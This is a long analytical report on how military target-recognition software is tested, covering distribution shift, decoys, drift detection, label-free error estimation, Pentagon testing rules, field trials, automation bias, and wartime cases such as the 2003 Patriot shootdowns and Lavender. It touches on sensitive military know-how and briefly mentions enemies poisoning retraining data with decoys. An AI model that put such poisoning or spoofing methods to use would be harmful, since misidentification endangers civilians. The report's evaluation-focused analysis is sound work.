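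Deception differs from the other changes because the enemy is looking for errors. A developer's test measures how often errors happen by chance, but an enemy who discovers one reliable trick can repeat it on every vehicle. Suppose software with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% examines 10 launchers and 90 ordinary trucks. It reports about 9 launchers and 1 truck, so its precision is about 90%. If the enemy replaces the trucks with 90 decoy launchers and the software reports 80% of them, it makes 72 false reports and its precision drops to 11%. A military that fires on those reports wastes missiles and endangers anyone living near a decoy.

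Camouflage mainly lowers recall. Altered markings can cause errors even after developers respond to them. If an enemy paints red crosses on launchers, which the law of war forbids, developers might retrain the model to give the cross less weight, and it could then misidentify more real ambulances. A captured tank looks the same, but its correct label changes from "enemy" to "friendly".

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons lists decoys, spoofing and jamming among the causes of failure. It requires tests to give confidence that a weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers can try only the countermeasures they know or can imagine, so a good result is weak evidence that the weapon will work against a new one.

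### The Air Force test of 2021

The best-known military example is an experimental US Air Force target recognition program, described in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, December 2021). According to Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, the program first worked with an angled view of one surface-to-surface missile. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its own confidence was 90%.

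The article does not give the number of images or the program's score before the switch. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is unclear which change lowered the score most. Some later accounts also overstate the result. Military Times wrote in 2026 that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test.

The program's high confidence was worse than its low accuracy, and Simpson called it the more worrying part. Suppose the program labels 100 objects as missiles, 25 of them correctly, and the decision threshold is 0.8. If its scores fell to about 0.25 along with its accuracy, it would report none of the 100. The unit would lose a useful tool, but somebody would soon ask why the reports had stopped. With scores around 0.9, all 100 labels pass the threshold and 75 of them are wrong. An operator who sees a score of 0.9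 also has less reason to check the label, and a rule that refers low-scoring reports to a person would refer none of these.

Simpson blamed the training data. According to the article, better data is hard to get because a force may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other angles. Nobody can photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side the way a car company photographs pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images, but these can differ from real ones in ways that cause another shift between training and use.

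### Losses measured since then

The Air Force program is now five years old, but newer experiments still show large losses. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three networks to name the scene in an aerial photograph, such as a stretch of coast. They used the public collection RESISC45 for training and tested the networks on two others, AID and UC Merced, whose images came from different places and sources. Each comparison used only classes found in both collections.

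| Network | Accuracy on RESISC45, then on AID | Accuracy on RESISC45, then on UC Merced |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5%, then 88.2% | 98.2%, then 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.7%, then 91.0% | 98.4%, then 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9%, then 93.3% | 98.8%, then 91.5% |

Errors became three to nine times as common. The newest design, ViT-B/16, lost the least accuracy, so a better network helps. But the three networks scored nearly the same on RESISC45, so a buyer who saw only those scores would have had little reason to prefer it. Almansour and Tonguz also cite a 2026 benchmark in which even large models built for satellite and aerial images were not consistently robust when conditions changed.

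These were civilian scenes, which are probably easier to recognize than vehicles because the whole photograph helps to identify a scene such as a coast. Shaya's radar network, which had to tell 40 types of vehicle apart, scored 90.8% on familiar ground and 22.8% on new ground. Neither experiment included an enemy trying to cause errors.

Almansour and Tonguz point out that swapping one collection for another changes several things at once. A commander therefore cannot use their figures to determine how much accuracy a model would lose to snow alone. A useful military test would photograph the same launchers with the same camera before and after a snowfall.

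### Scoring single images

Once a model is in service, nobody supplies the correct labels, so its error rate is hard to measure directly. Engineers instead look for signs that the incoming data is unfamiliar. One approach gives every image an out-of-distribution score, which is meant to be high for images unlike the training data.

The simplest version treats a low top class score from the model as a warning. It would have failed in the Air Force's test, where the scores stayed high. Another version, the Mahalanobis distance, uses measurements from the network's internal layers to calculate how far an image lies from the average of the nearest class, relative to the normal spread of that class. If one such measurement is usually between 8 and 12 for launchers, a value of 20 is suspicious even if the model gives the object a launcher score of 0.95.

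Almansour and Tonguz tested six scores of this kind on ResNet-18, with UC Merced as the unfamiliar image collection. When a familiar image was paired with an unfamiliar one, the unfamiliar image was rated as stranger 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A cut-off that classified 95% of one group correctly misclassified 83% to 88% of the other. A unit that relied on such a score would probably have to either reject most ordinary images or accept most unfamiliar ones.

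The scores are quick to compute, at 0.1 to 3.7 milliseconds per image on a data-centre processor, but they are particularly weak against decoys. The better a decoy imitates a launcher, the more its image resembles the training data and the less unusual it scores.

### Comparing batches

Software can also collect a batch of new images and compare it with a reference set from before deployment. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one measurement at a time, such as brightness. For every possible level, it finds the share of images in each set that fall below that level, and its result is the largest gap between the two shares. If half the reference images but 90% of the new ones are darker than some level, the result is at least 0.4.

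Chance alone produces some gap between a batch and the reference set, and the gap tends to be larger in small batches. With a large reference set, about 5% of unshifted batches of 16 images have a gap above 0.33, while about 5% of unshifted batches of 64 have a gap above 0.17. A true gap of 0.25 would therefore often go undetected in a batch of 16 but usually be detected in a batch of 64.

A network may compute 512 internal measurements of each image. If engineers tested each measurement for differences from the reference set with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an ordinary batch would cause about 26 false alarms on average, so they have to set a much stricter limit for each measurement. Successive video frames also cause false alarms. A drone hovering over one field records 64 nearly identical frames, which differ from the reference set even though nothing important has changed.

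Almansour and Tonguz tested batches of 16, 32 and 64 images and generally detected the shift more often in the larger ones. One method, the Cramér–von Mises test, did well even with 16. It measures the gaps between two distributions at every level instead of only the largest gap. Their detection rate counts only batches that had shifted, so it does not show how many false alarms a unit would get.

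Larger batches also take longer to fill. A drone that photographs one new scene per second needs 64 seconds to fill a batch of 64. At 20 metres per second, it flies about 1.3 kilometres before the test can start. That delay is acceptable for an analyst who reviews the day's imagery, but a munition may have attacked by then.

A drift alarm means only that the images have changed. Grass that turns from green to brown may trigger one without affecting accuracy. A single decoy among 64 vehicles will probably not trigger an alarm, even though the missile targets it.

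### Estimating accuracy without labels

When conditions change, a commander wants to know how often the software is now wrong. The easiest way to estimate this is to average the software's confidence scores. If 1,000 answers have an average score of 0.9, the estimated accuracy is 90%. For the Air Force's program, this method would have given an estimate of 90% when the true accuracy was about 25%.

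A more careful way to estimate the error rate is to set a threshold on the model's confidence scores. Suppose a model misclassifies 5% of labelled images before deployment. Engineers choose a threshold that 5% of all those labelled images score below, such as 0.6. If 20% of images in the field score below 0.6, they estimate an error rate of 20%. This corrects for scores that were always a little too high, but it fails if the model starts to make mistakes with high scores. Engineers can also train a second model and count how often the two disagree, but models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, which this count misses.

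*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for estimating a detector's error rate without labelled data. The researchers used 71 recordings from a radar at Yantai, on the Chinese coast, each about a minute long and all made over less than three days in seas of varying roughness. The targets were two steel buoys, passing cargo ships and one simulated target added to the data. The researchers trained eight detectors on one recording each, used every method to estimate each detector's error rate on the other 70, and compared the estimates with the true rates.

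| Method | Average miss with 2 classes | Average miss with 5 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32 points | 38 points |
| Threshold on confidence | 27 points | 32 points |
| New method | 2 points | 6 points |

The confidence-based methods tended to underestimate the detectors' error rates. Their estimates were least accurate when the true error rate was high, which is when a warning matters most. The averages in the table weight the high-error and low-error groups of recordings equally, so that the many easy recordings do not obscure the results on the difficult ones. The estimate for a typical recording would therefore be closer to the true error rate than these averages suggest.

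The new method compares the mix of the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in its training data. If half the training examples were targets and the detector now labels 90% of its inputs as targets, at least 40% of the answers would have to change to restore the original mix. The method uses that 40% as its basic estimate of the error rate. The most accurate version also sets a threshold so that a few strange outputs cannot distort the result.

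The basic estimate works only while the true mix of objects stays the same, which it rarely does in war. If half the training objects were launchers and the scene has 10 launchers among 10,000 objects, the estimated error rate would be about 50% even for a perfect model. Underestimating the error is more dangerous. If a model confidently mistakes 20 of 100 launchers for trucks and 20 of 100 trucks for launchers, the totals don't change, so the estimate would be 0% when the true rate is 20%. The experiment barely tested these cases, because it used one radar covering the same stretch of sea throughout.

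Zang and colleagues note that unlabelled data and a detector's outputs do not generally determine its true accuracy without further assumptions, so a better formula cannot completely solve this problem. Somebody has to find out what at least some of the objects were. If analysts check 59 randomly chosen launcher reports from the new conditions and all are correct, they can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such reports are false. Many units can do this check, but it doesn't measure how many launchers the software missed.

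### Responding to a shift

Limits on place, time and target type are the most dependable safeguard, because they don't require the software to detect its own errors. If testers covered only open desert in summer, a commander can restrict the weapon to those conditions. The directive's rules on time and area serve the same purpose. However, a decoy can still stand inside the permitted area, and jamming can prevent a weapon from reliably determining its location.

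Software can also report "unknown" instead of classifying an unfamiliar object. This protects ambulances only if the rule for reporting "unknown" picks out the right images, and most of the single-image scores described above are too weak for that. A rule based on known facts, like Shaya's check on the viewing angle, is safer.

Images that the system declines to classify usually go to a person, and a shift in conditions can produce many of them at once. Suppose a system examines 500 objects an hour and normally refers 2% of them, or 10, to an analyst. If snow raises that share to 40%, the analyst gets 200 an hour, or one every 18 seconds, and each image is harder to judge. Several Ukrainian drone companies told Military Times that a person always makes the final decision to strike. That arrangement doesn't depend on the software detecting a shift, but a decoy that fools the software can also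 fool the operator.

Retraining deals with the cause but takes the longest. The unit has to collect images in the new conditions, label them correctly and train a new version, and conditions such as snow cover may change again before it finishes. The National Academies warned in 2023 that new data could make a model much worse if it was corrupted or if an enemy had poisoned it by planting misleading examples. An enemy who knows that a force retrains on recent drone imagery has a reason to put decoys where the drones will see them.

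### American rules on monitoring and new tests

US rules require forces to watch for shift but do not define how much of it is too much. Under the directive, the service that owns a weapon has to monitor it for changes in design or environment that call for more tests. The Department of Defense's testing manual adds several duties:

- The programme manager must write down which criteria will trigger new operational or live fire tests after fielding.
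- The test strategy must include a monitoring plan and name the measures that testers will repeat as sensors, data and threats change.
- Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train the model, including whether they do so during a test.
- Test organisations must "enable timely detection of data drift", which means gradual change in the incoming data.

The manual leaves each programme to decide what "timely" means and how much drift should trigger new tests. A good trigger would be specific, such as more than 5% of a week's images coming from outside the tested range of angles, or analysts finding two false reports in a sample of 59. A vague trigger, such as "significant degradation", would also meet the requirement. GAO's survey suggests that some teams are not yet ready to set a trigger, since those on three of the ten projects surveyed did not know whether anyone would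 monitor the outputs.

The directive also covers changes that the force makes itself. Changes made after the first operational tests must go through new checks, using automated tools wherever feasible, to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The glossary does not define those features, so a programme could argue that the false-positive rate for ambulances is not one of them.

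The director of operational testing can also order extra tests for each new or revised "operating state", such as searching, tracking or attacking, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system. This suits conventional software, in which a new function often brings a new state. But a retrained recognition model may leave these states unchanged and make different mistakes in each.

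A substantial update to an approved autonomous weapon can also require new senior and legal reviews. These rules mostly apply once someone decides that a change is large enough. No one makes that decision when an enemy introduces a new decoy, so the monitoring plan has to include a way to detect it.

### Fast updates and valid test results

Under the directive, developers must be able to reprogram a weapon quickly, but the services must also test each change. In 2023, the National Academies similarly urged the Air Force to improve fielded models quickly with data and comments from users, but warned that any update could change performance significantly. They recommended that models retrained in the field undergo regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to check whether anything has got worse.

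A model that never changes will fall behind an enemy who adapts, but each new version needs its own test evidence. If a full test takes three weeks and developers release an update every two weeks, each version will be replaced before its test ends. Supporting a claim of less than 1% error in even one set of conditions takes 299 error-free trials per version, or 7,774 a year at that pace.

Testers can avoid part of this work by comparing the new version with the old one. The manual mentions differential testing, in which testers run similar programs on the same inputs and look for differences. Suppose a full test has shown that the old version's error rate is below 1%, and the new version gives a different label to 40 of 10,000 images from the same population. The new version can add errors only on those 40 images, so its error rate can be at most about 0.4 percentage points higher. The limit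 becomes about 1.4%, plus an allowance for sampling error, and nobody has to label all 10,000 images.

This comparison cannot replace all further testing. If those 10,000 images include 200 ambulances and all 40 changed labels belong to them, the error rate for ambulances could have risen by 20 percentage points. After five updates that each change 0.4% of the labels, the upper limit on the overall error rate could reach 3%, and testers would need another full test to lower that limit. The comparison also covers only the old conditions, so if developers retrained the model for snow, testers still need new trials in snow.

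Regression tests on stored images are quick enough to run on every update, but testers need to keep adding images, including examples of whatever prompted the update. Until a new version passes, the unit can keep using the old one within its tested limits. The unit can also run both versions together and record the new version's reports without acting on them.

All of this takes staff and time, and the U.S. government is pressing for speed. The presidential memorandum ordering a revision of the directive also requires a review every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). These reviews could help if they added clear triggers for retesting models. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) feared that a rapid revision would put troops and allies at risk. In a letter to Hegseth, he asked how the department would reduce the danger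 if the new rules sped up fielding or shortened testing.

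## Field trials, simulation and tests with operators

A weapon can hit the wrong vehicle even if its recognition model passed every test on stored images. After the model labels an object, other software tracks it, an operator may have to approve the attack, and motors aim the gun. These steps stop some recognition errors and introduce other errors. In its testing manual, the Department of Defense therefore tells operational testers to examine the consequences of a system's errors as well as the model's performance.

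### From a wrong label to a hit

The model in the invented test of 300 vehicles found 90% of launchers and labelled 4% of ambulances as launchers. The rest of the weapon might perform like this:

| Step | Launcher | Ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports a launcher | 90% | 4% |
| The tracker follows the vehicle until the operator decides | 90% | 90% |
| The operator approves the attack | 95% | 20% |
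| The shot hits | 80% | 80% |
| All four happen | 62% | 0.6% |

Each percentage is a share of the vehicles that got through the previous step, so testers can multiply the percentages to get the rate for the whole weapon. The model misses 10% of launchers, but the weapon fails to hit 38% of them. The model misidentifies 4% of ambulances, and the weapon hits about 1 in 170 of them.

Only the model and the operator distinguish between the two vehicles. The weapon tracks and hits both equally well, so a more accurate gun makes a wrong label more dangerous. If every shot hit, the weapon would hit a quarter more ambulances.

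These figures are for one encounter. If a drone passes the same ambulance ten times and the model's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report is 34%. Models tend to repeat their errors on the same object, so the real figure would be lower, but a long patrol can still produce far more false reports than one would expect from the rate for a single encounter.

Some system errors do not appear in a confusion matrix. If an ambulance drives past a launcher, the tracker may lose the launcher and follow the ambulance instead. The weapon then fires at the ambulance, even though the model labelled the launcher correctly and the operator approved the right target. Developers may also compress a model to fit the small processor in a weapon, which can change the model's outputs. The manual tells testers to consider this effect, which they can do most simply by testing the compressed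 version.

Karlson, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input*, simulated a gun turret to measure how recognition software affects aim. The turret pointed at the centre of the box a detector had drawn around a small drone. For a target 1,000 metres away, the centre of the box was off by an average of about 22 centimetres, and the turret added an average of about 25 centimetres when it started from the corner of the image. Almost all the variation in the total error came from the detector, because its worst errors reached 14 metres while the turret's never exceeded about 42 centimetres.

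The researchers then sorted the detections into five groups by how well the boxes overlapped the true ones, and calculated each group's chance of a hit. Better overlap meant more hits at short range. Beyond 2,000 metres the chance of a hit fell below 10% for every group, because errors in the shell's flight mattered more than the accuracy of the box.

Average precision, a standard score, would have hidden much of this difference. When any overlap of at least 0.5 counted as correct, it was 0.99 or 1.0 for four of the five groups, although their average overlap ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. The 0.5 threshold was also too strict for large targets. In one close-up image, 11 boxes had an overlap below 0.5 but gave a 100% chance of a hit because they lay inside the drone's true box. Confidence scores of 0.99 or higher did not guarantee good aim either, and among these detections the score had almost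 no linear relationship with the aiming error.

The study used stationary targets and tested the detector on the same 760 images used to train it, so its errors on new images of a moving drone would probably be larger. The study also assumed that the object in the box was always a legitimate target, but if it were an ambulance, a high chance of a hit would be the worst result.

### How testers run a field trial

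Tests with stored images and simulated turrets leave out the enemy and most of the crew, so an operational trial of target recognition needs both an opponent and ordinary users.

Testers choose a range with terrain similar to where the unit expects to fight. They bring real launchers, civilian lorries and decoys, and fit each with a satellite positioning recorder. An opposing force, a unit that plays the enemy, hides and moves the vehicles. Soldiers with normal training then operate the system. They get no help from the developer's engineers and do not know how many targets are present. Afterwards, testers compare the time and place of each reported target with the recorded positions.

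The scoring rule matters as much here as it does for bounding boxes on an image. If a report counts as correct whenever it falls within 30 metres of a launcher, a false report on an ambulance parked 20 metres from the launcher will count as correct. Testers also need separate records of the model's label, the operator's decision and the aim point, so that when a shot goes wrong they can tell which step to fix.

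A good trial includes many civilian vehicles and some runs with no targets. If every vehicle on the range were a target, an operator could get a perfect score by approving every report.

The services rarely design exercises for this kind of measurement. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes one at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in the summer of 2020. A program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The exercise showed that the connection from image to launcher worked, but a test with one tank on a training ground could not measure how often the program would wrongly propose something else, such as a bus.

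In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the corps later developed the Maven Smart System, which combines Project Maven's recognition software with other intelligence. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the corps used the system to match the best artillery firing efficiency in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers. However, a force could achieve the same saving in staff while hitting more of the wrong vehicles.

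*Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (St Clair, 2025) reports that the series continued in December 2025, when soldiers, airmen, marines and industry partners shared targeting data through Maven while testing drones and defences against them. Having companies present helps to fix faults quickly, but if their engineers also help run the system, the results will be better than an ordinary unit could expect.

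The typical user may also change. Lafontaine (2025) reports in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* that Army researchers want to put aided target recognition on small drones for infantry squads. A soldier looking at a small screen under fire will probably catch fewer errors than an analyst in a command post, so a trial with analysts would not be enough to approve the software for squads.

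Some detailed results are secret. The Pentagon's operational test office produced 47 reports in fiscal 2024, including a classified assessment of the missile defence system, according to DOT&E's *2024 Executive Summary*. Militaries have good reason to keep recall under different conditions secret, because an enemy could use a published figure for launchers under nets to learn whether nets work. They have less reason to hide how often a system mistakes ambulances for targets, although an enemy who knew the rate was very low might disguise launchers as ambulances.

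### Simulation and rare events

Testers can use a simulator to check how a system responds when an ambulance drives into view seconds before a weapon fires. In field trials, they cannot send a crewed ambulance into an area where shells are landing, and waiting for chance encounters would take too long. If one engagement in 500 involved an ambulance, they would need about 149,500 engagements to collect the 299 error-free trials that support an error rate below 1%. In a simulator, they can create all 299 encounters and vary when the ambulance appears.

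The simulated error rate applies only when an ambulance appears. If that rate is 1% and an ambulance appears in one engagement out of 500, the weapon would fire on an ambulance about once in 50,000 engagements. In a town where ambulances appear in one engagement out of five, it would fire on one about once in 500. Planners cannot get the frequency of ambulances from the simulator, so they have to find it elsewhere.

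The testing manual requires test strategies to include simulation for "infrequent and dangerous conditions". It also calls for mixed tests that connect live equipment to people in simulators and to fully simulated forces. Air-defence testers have injected realistic target scenes into live Patriot missile batteries, according to DOT&E's *2023 Annual Report*. Testers of the F-35 fighter used a simulator to run scenarios with dense enemy threats that they could not complete in open air, according to DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report*. Neither example gives an error rate for recognising vehicles, but both show that the test office accepts simulation where live tests are impractical.

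Replaying recorded video is cheaper than restaging a dangerous event. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes an American drone crew that was about to strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When the military later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. This is good evidence that software can help protect civilians, but it is a single case in which the human had been slow. Testers would have to run Maven on many hours of ordinary video to learn how often it would falsely detect a shepherd.

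A simulation also needs its own test. The manual requires testers to check how faithfully it represents the system and its environment. Similar error rates in the real and simulated versions are not enough, as an invented comparison shows. Testers photograph 200 vehicles and make a synthetic copy of each picture:

| | Correct on synthetic image | Wrong on synthetic image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on real image | 172 | 8 |
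| Wrong on real image | 18 | 2 |

The model is right on 90% of the real images and 95% of the synthetic ones, but the simulation reproduced only 2 of the 20 real errors, so it would be a poor way to find out which vehicles the model misidentifies. The two accuracy figures can be misleadingly close if developers used the same image generator for training, because the model may have learned artifacts of the generator, such as shadows with unusually sharp edges.

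### Proposals to reform the tests

Each programme can build its own simulator, but this repeats work and makes results hard to compare. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes common, validated tools for testers and contractors. These might include models of terrain and enemy threats. Shared tools would save money, but a fault in one would affect every programme that used it. If a common model made camouflage nets too transparent, for example, every programme would overestimate its recall. Each would therefore still need some field trials to check the simulator.

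CNAS also wants programme offices to work with testers and operators early and to keep revising performance measures, because a technical score may not predict how well a system does its job. The turret study supports this, since average precision was nearly perfect for groups with very different overlap. CNAS also says contracts should disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers do not overlook a model inside a component.

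Another proposal is to adapt the safety rules for test ranges to uncrewed systems. A drone that crashes doesn't kill a pilot, so rules written for crewed aircraft may prevent useful tests. Adapting the rules is sensible for an unarmed camera drone, but an armed drone that misidentifies a vehicle on the range still endangers people nearby, and the rules should continue to treat that risk separately.

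These reforms need staff, but less than three months after CNAS published its report in March 2025, Hegseth ordered the cuts at the operational test office. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* suggests placing data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations. These teams could collect results where units use the software, but they would be less independent than an outside test office.

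### Maven against human analysts

The best-known comparison between military recognition software and people dates from 2024. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and its success rate dropped elsewhere. The summary doesn't give the number of objects or the rate of false reports, so it isn't clear whether "correctly" refers to recall or accuracy.

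Figures published since then measure different things. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the success rate of models fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. The software also performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on tanks that had lost their turrets. Long after its deployment in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre.

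Software with a lower success rate than an analyst can still be as useful, because it can search a much larger area. If there is one launcher per square kilometre, an analyst who finds 84% of them and has time to search 10 square kilometres finds about 8, while software that finds 60% and searches 100 square kilometres finds 60. At ten false detections per square kilometre, however, the software also produces 1,000 false reports, which would take an analyst almost 17 hours to check at one minute each.

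Forces can use software and analysts together, so a more useful trial would compare analysts working alone with analysts using the software, on the same ground and in the same time.

### Whether people catch the errors

People who use software can rely on it too much, which psychologists call automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide.

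In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was correct, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. If training has the same effect, a short course could make operators rely on software more before longer experience makes them rely on it less. A trial should therefore use operators with as much experience of AI as the eventual users.

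Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Participants also had good reason to accept advice, because they got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

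The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that people ignore good advice more often than they follow bad advice. This conclusion is doubtful because only about half the advice was correct, so rejecting it in 45% of all trials would mean rejecting it about nine times in ten. Judging by the number of trials, the 45% seems to include cases where the advice agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to change.

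The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, 8.5% of the time compared with 4.6%. In the experiment, the description had no connection with whether the advice was correct, so the cadets' extra trust was not well calibrated, although Kahn and colleagues see it that way. A certificate could have the same effect in the field. Operators who hear that software passed its tests may check it less carefully in snow, even if all the tests took place in a desert.

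The experiment is probably weak evidence about long shifts, because the whole survey took a median of 12 minutes. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Better software could therefore make human checks less effective. The experiment also could not measure how often people overlook an object because the software has not reported it.

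### When a human check lowers the error rate

The effect of a check depends on what the person is allowed to do. If an operator can only approve or reject the software's reports, the check cannot create new false reports, but it also cannot recover targets that the software missed. It removes some false reports and loses some true ones. The balance depends on the scene, as the two earlier scenes of 10,000 objects show. As before, the operator rejects 95% of false reports, but now also rejects 5% of true ones by mistake:

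| Scene | False reports removed | True reports lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 targets | 95 of about 100 | fewer than 1 of 9 |
| 5,000 targets | about 48 of 50 | 225 of 4,500 |

The check removes most of the errors when there are few targets, but with 5,000 targets it raises the total number of errors from 550 to about 728. A commander may still want the check in that case, because striking a bus is worse than missing a launcher.

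A force may also be tempted to lower the decision threshold because an operator checks the results. In the earlier threshold table, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 raised the number of other vehicles misidentified as launchers from 6 to 30. An operator would have to reject 24 of those 30 just to restore the original false-positive rate.

The calculation changes when a person makes a judgement first and then sees the software's advice, as in the aircraft experiments. Let A be the person's accuracy alone and q the software's accuracy. Let c be the chance that the person accepts a correction that is right, and s the chance of accepting one that is wrong. If there are two possible answers and the errors are independent, advice improves accuracy when:

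(1 − A) × q × c > A × (1 − q) × s

The left side is the share of cases in which the software's advice leads the person to correct a mistake, and the right side is the share in which it leads the person to abandon a correct answer. If the person accepts good and bad corrections equally often, the condition becomes q > A, so the advice helps only if the software is more accurate than the person.

The 2024 Maven figures illustrate this, although the real task had more than two possible answers. With analysts 84% accurate and the software 60% accurate, analysts would have to accept correct changes from the software more than 3.5 times as readily as wrong ones to improve their accuracy. If the software were 95% accurate, they would improve even if they could not tell correct changes from wrong ones.

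Testers need to observe operators handling false reports to find the actual rates, and good software produces few such reports. Under the zero-error rule, operators must catch all of 29 false reports to support a claim that they catch more than 90%. If one report in 100 is false, they would have to review about 2,900 reports to see 29 false ones. Testers can plant extra false reports to shorten the trial, but operators who see errors often are likely to be more alert than they would be in service.

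## What wartime records show

The most convincing error rates for target recognition would come from combat, because operators may behave differently in a trial than in a war, but very few usable wartime rates exist.

### Why combat seldom gives an error rate

Testers know what every object on a range is and choose which ones to show the software. In combat, commanders choose to strike the targets that look most certain. Suppose software reports 100 vehicles as launchers and 80 of them really are. A careful commander strikes the 50 most convincing, of which 48 are launchers. The strike record shows an error rate of 4%, although 20% of the software's reports were wrong. Among the 50 vehicles that nobody struck, 36% of the reports were wrong.

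Missed targets are even harder to find in wartime records. If the software overlooks a launcher under a net, nobody records the miss, so strike records can't be used to calculate recall, the share of real targets that the software detects.

It is also hard to establish what a strike hit. The wreck may be unrecognisable or behind enemy lines, and the force that fired usually decides whether it hit the right target. In August 2021 an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul, and senior officers at first defended the strike as a justified attack on a militant. The Department of Defense accepted responsibility in less than a month, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), but a tally made in the first week would have counted the strike as correct.

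### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system that US forces took to Iraq in 2003 classified radar tracks by fixed rules about speed, height and flight path, not by machine learning. Two governments investigated its use there and published their findings, which is rare.

On the night of 22 March, a US battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. The software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot.

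The UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident report on the Tornado blamed a combination of factors. The rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad because they covered types found worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's crew had trained on generic threats and had little practice in spotting false alarms. The battery lacked some of its communications equipment, the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and the crew had about a minute to decide.

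The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). Exercises before the war had shown that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft worked poorly, and nobody had fixed it. The board also criticised the largely automatic procedures, which suit a heavy missile attack, and training that taught operators to trust the software. Iraq fired few missiles, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so few of the objects the Patriots faced were targets, much as in the earlier example of 10 targets among 10,000 objects. The board mainly recommended giving operators more control, with better identification equipment and data links.

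The Patriots also engaged nine ballistic missiles, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The same two shootdowns amount to about 1 per 20,000 coalition sorties. The board thought that Patriots had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, which would make the rate per observation even lower. Under the zero-error rule, testers would have needed about 60,000 error-free sorties before the war to support a claim that the rate was below 1 in 20,000 sorties.

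### Lavender's 10%

The best-known error rate from a recent war is that of Lavender. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024 that the system scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. It used data about their behaviour and contacts, such as frequent changes of phone or membership of a chat group with a known militant. Because Lavender did not recognise objects in images, its error rate is no guide to that of software that looks for launchers.

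Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. The staff judged that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved wide use of the lists. Random sampling was the right method. If 30 of 300 people sampled were wrongly marked, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is roughly 7% to 14%.

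But the 10% is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, or one minus precision. At one point Lavender had marked 37,000 people, a figure that Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) repeats. If the 10% held for all of them, about 3,700 were wrongly marked. Gaza had more than two million inhabitants, so the same result could accurately be reported as a false-positive rate below 0.2%.

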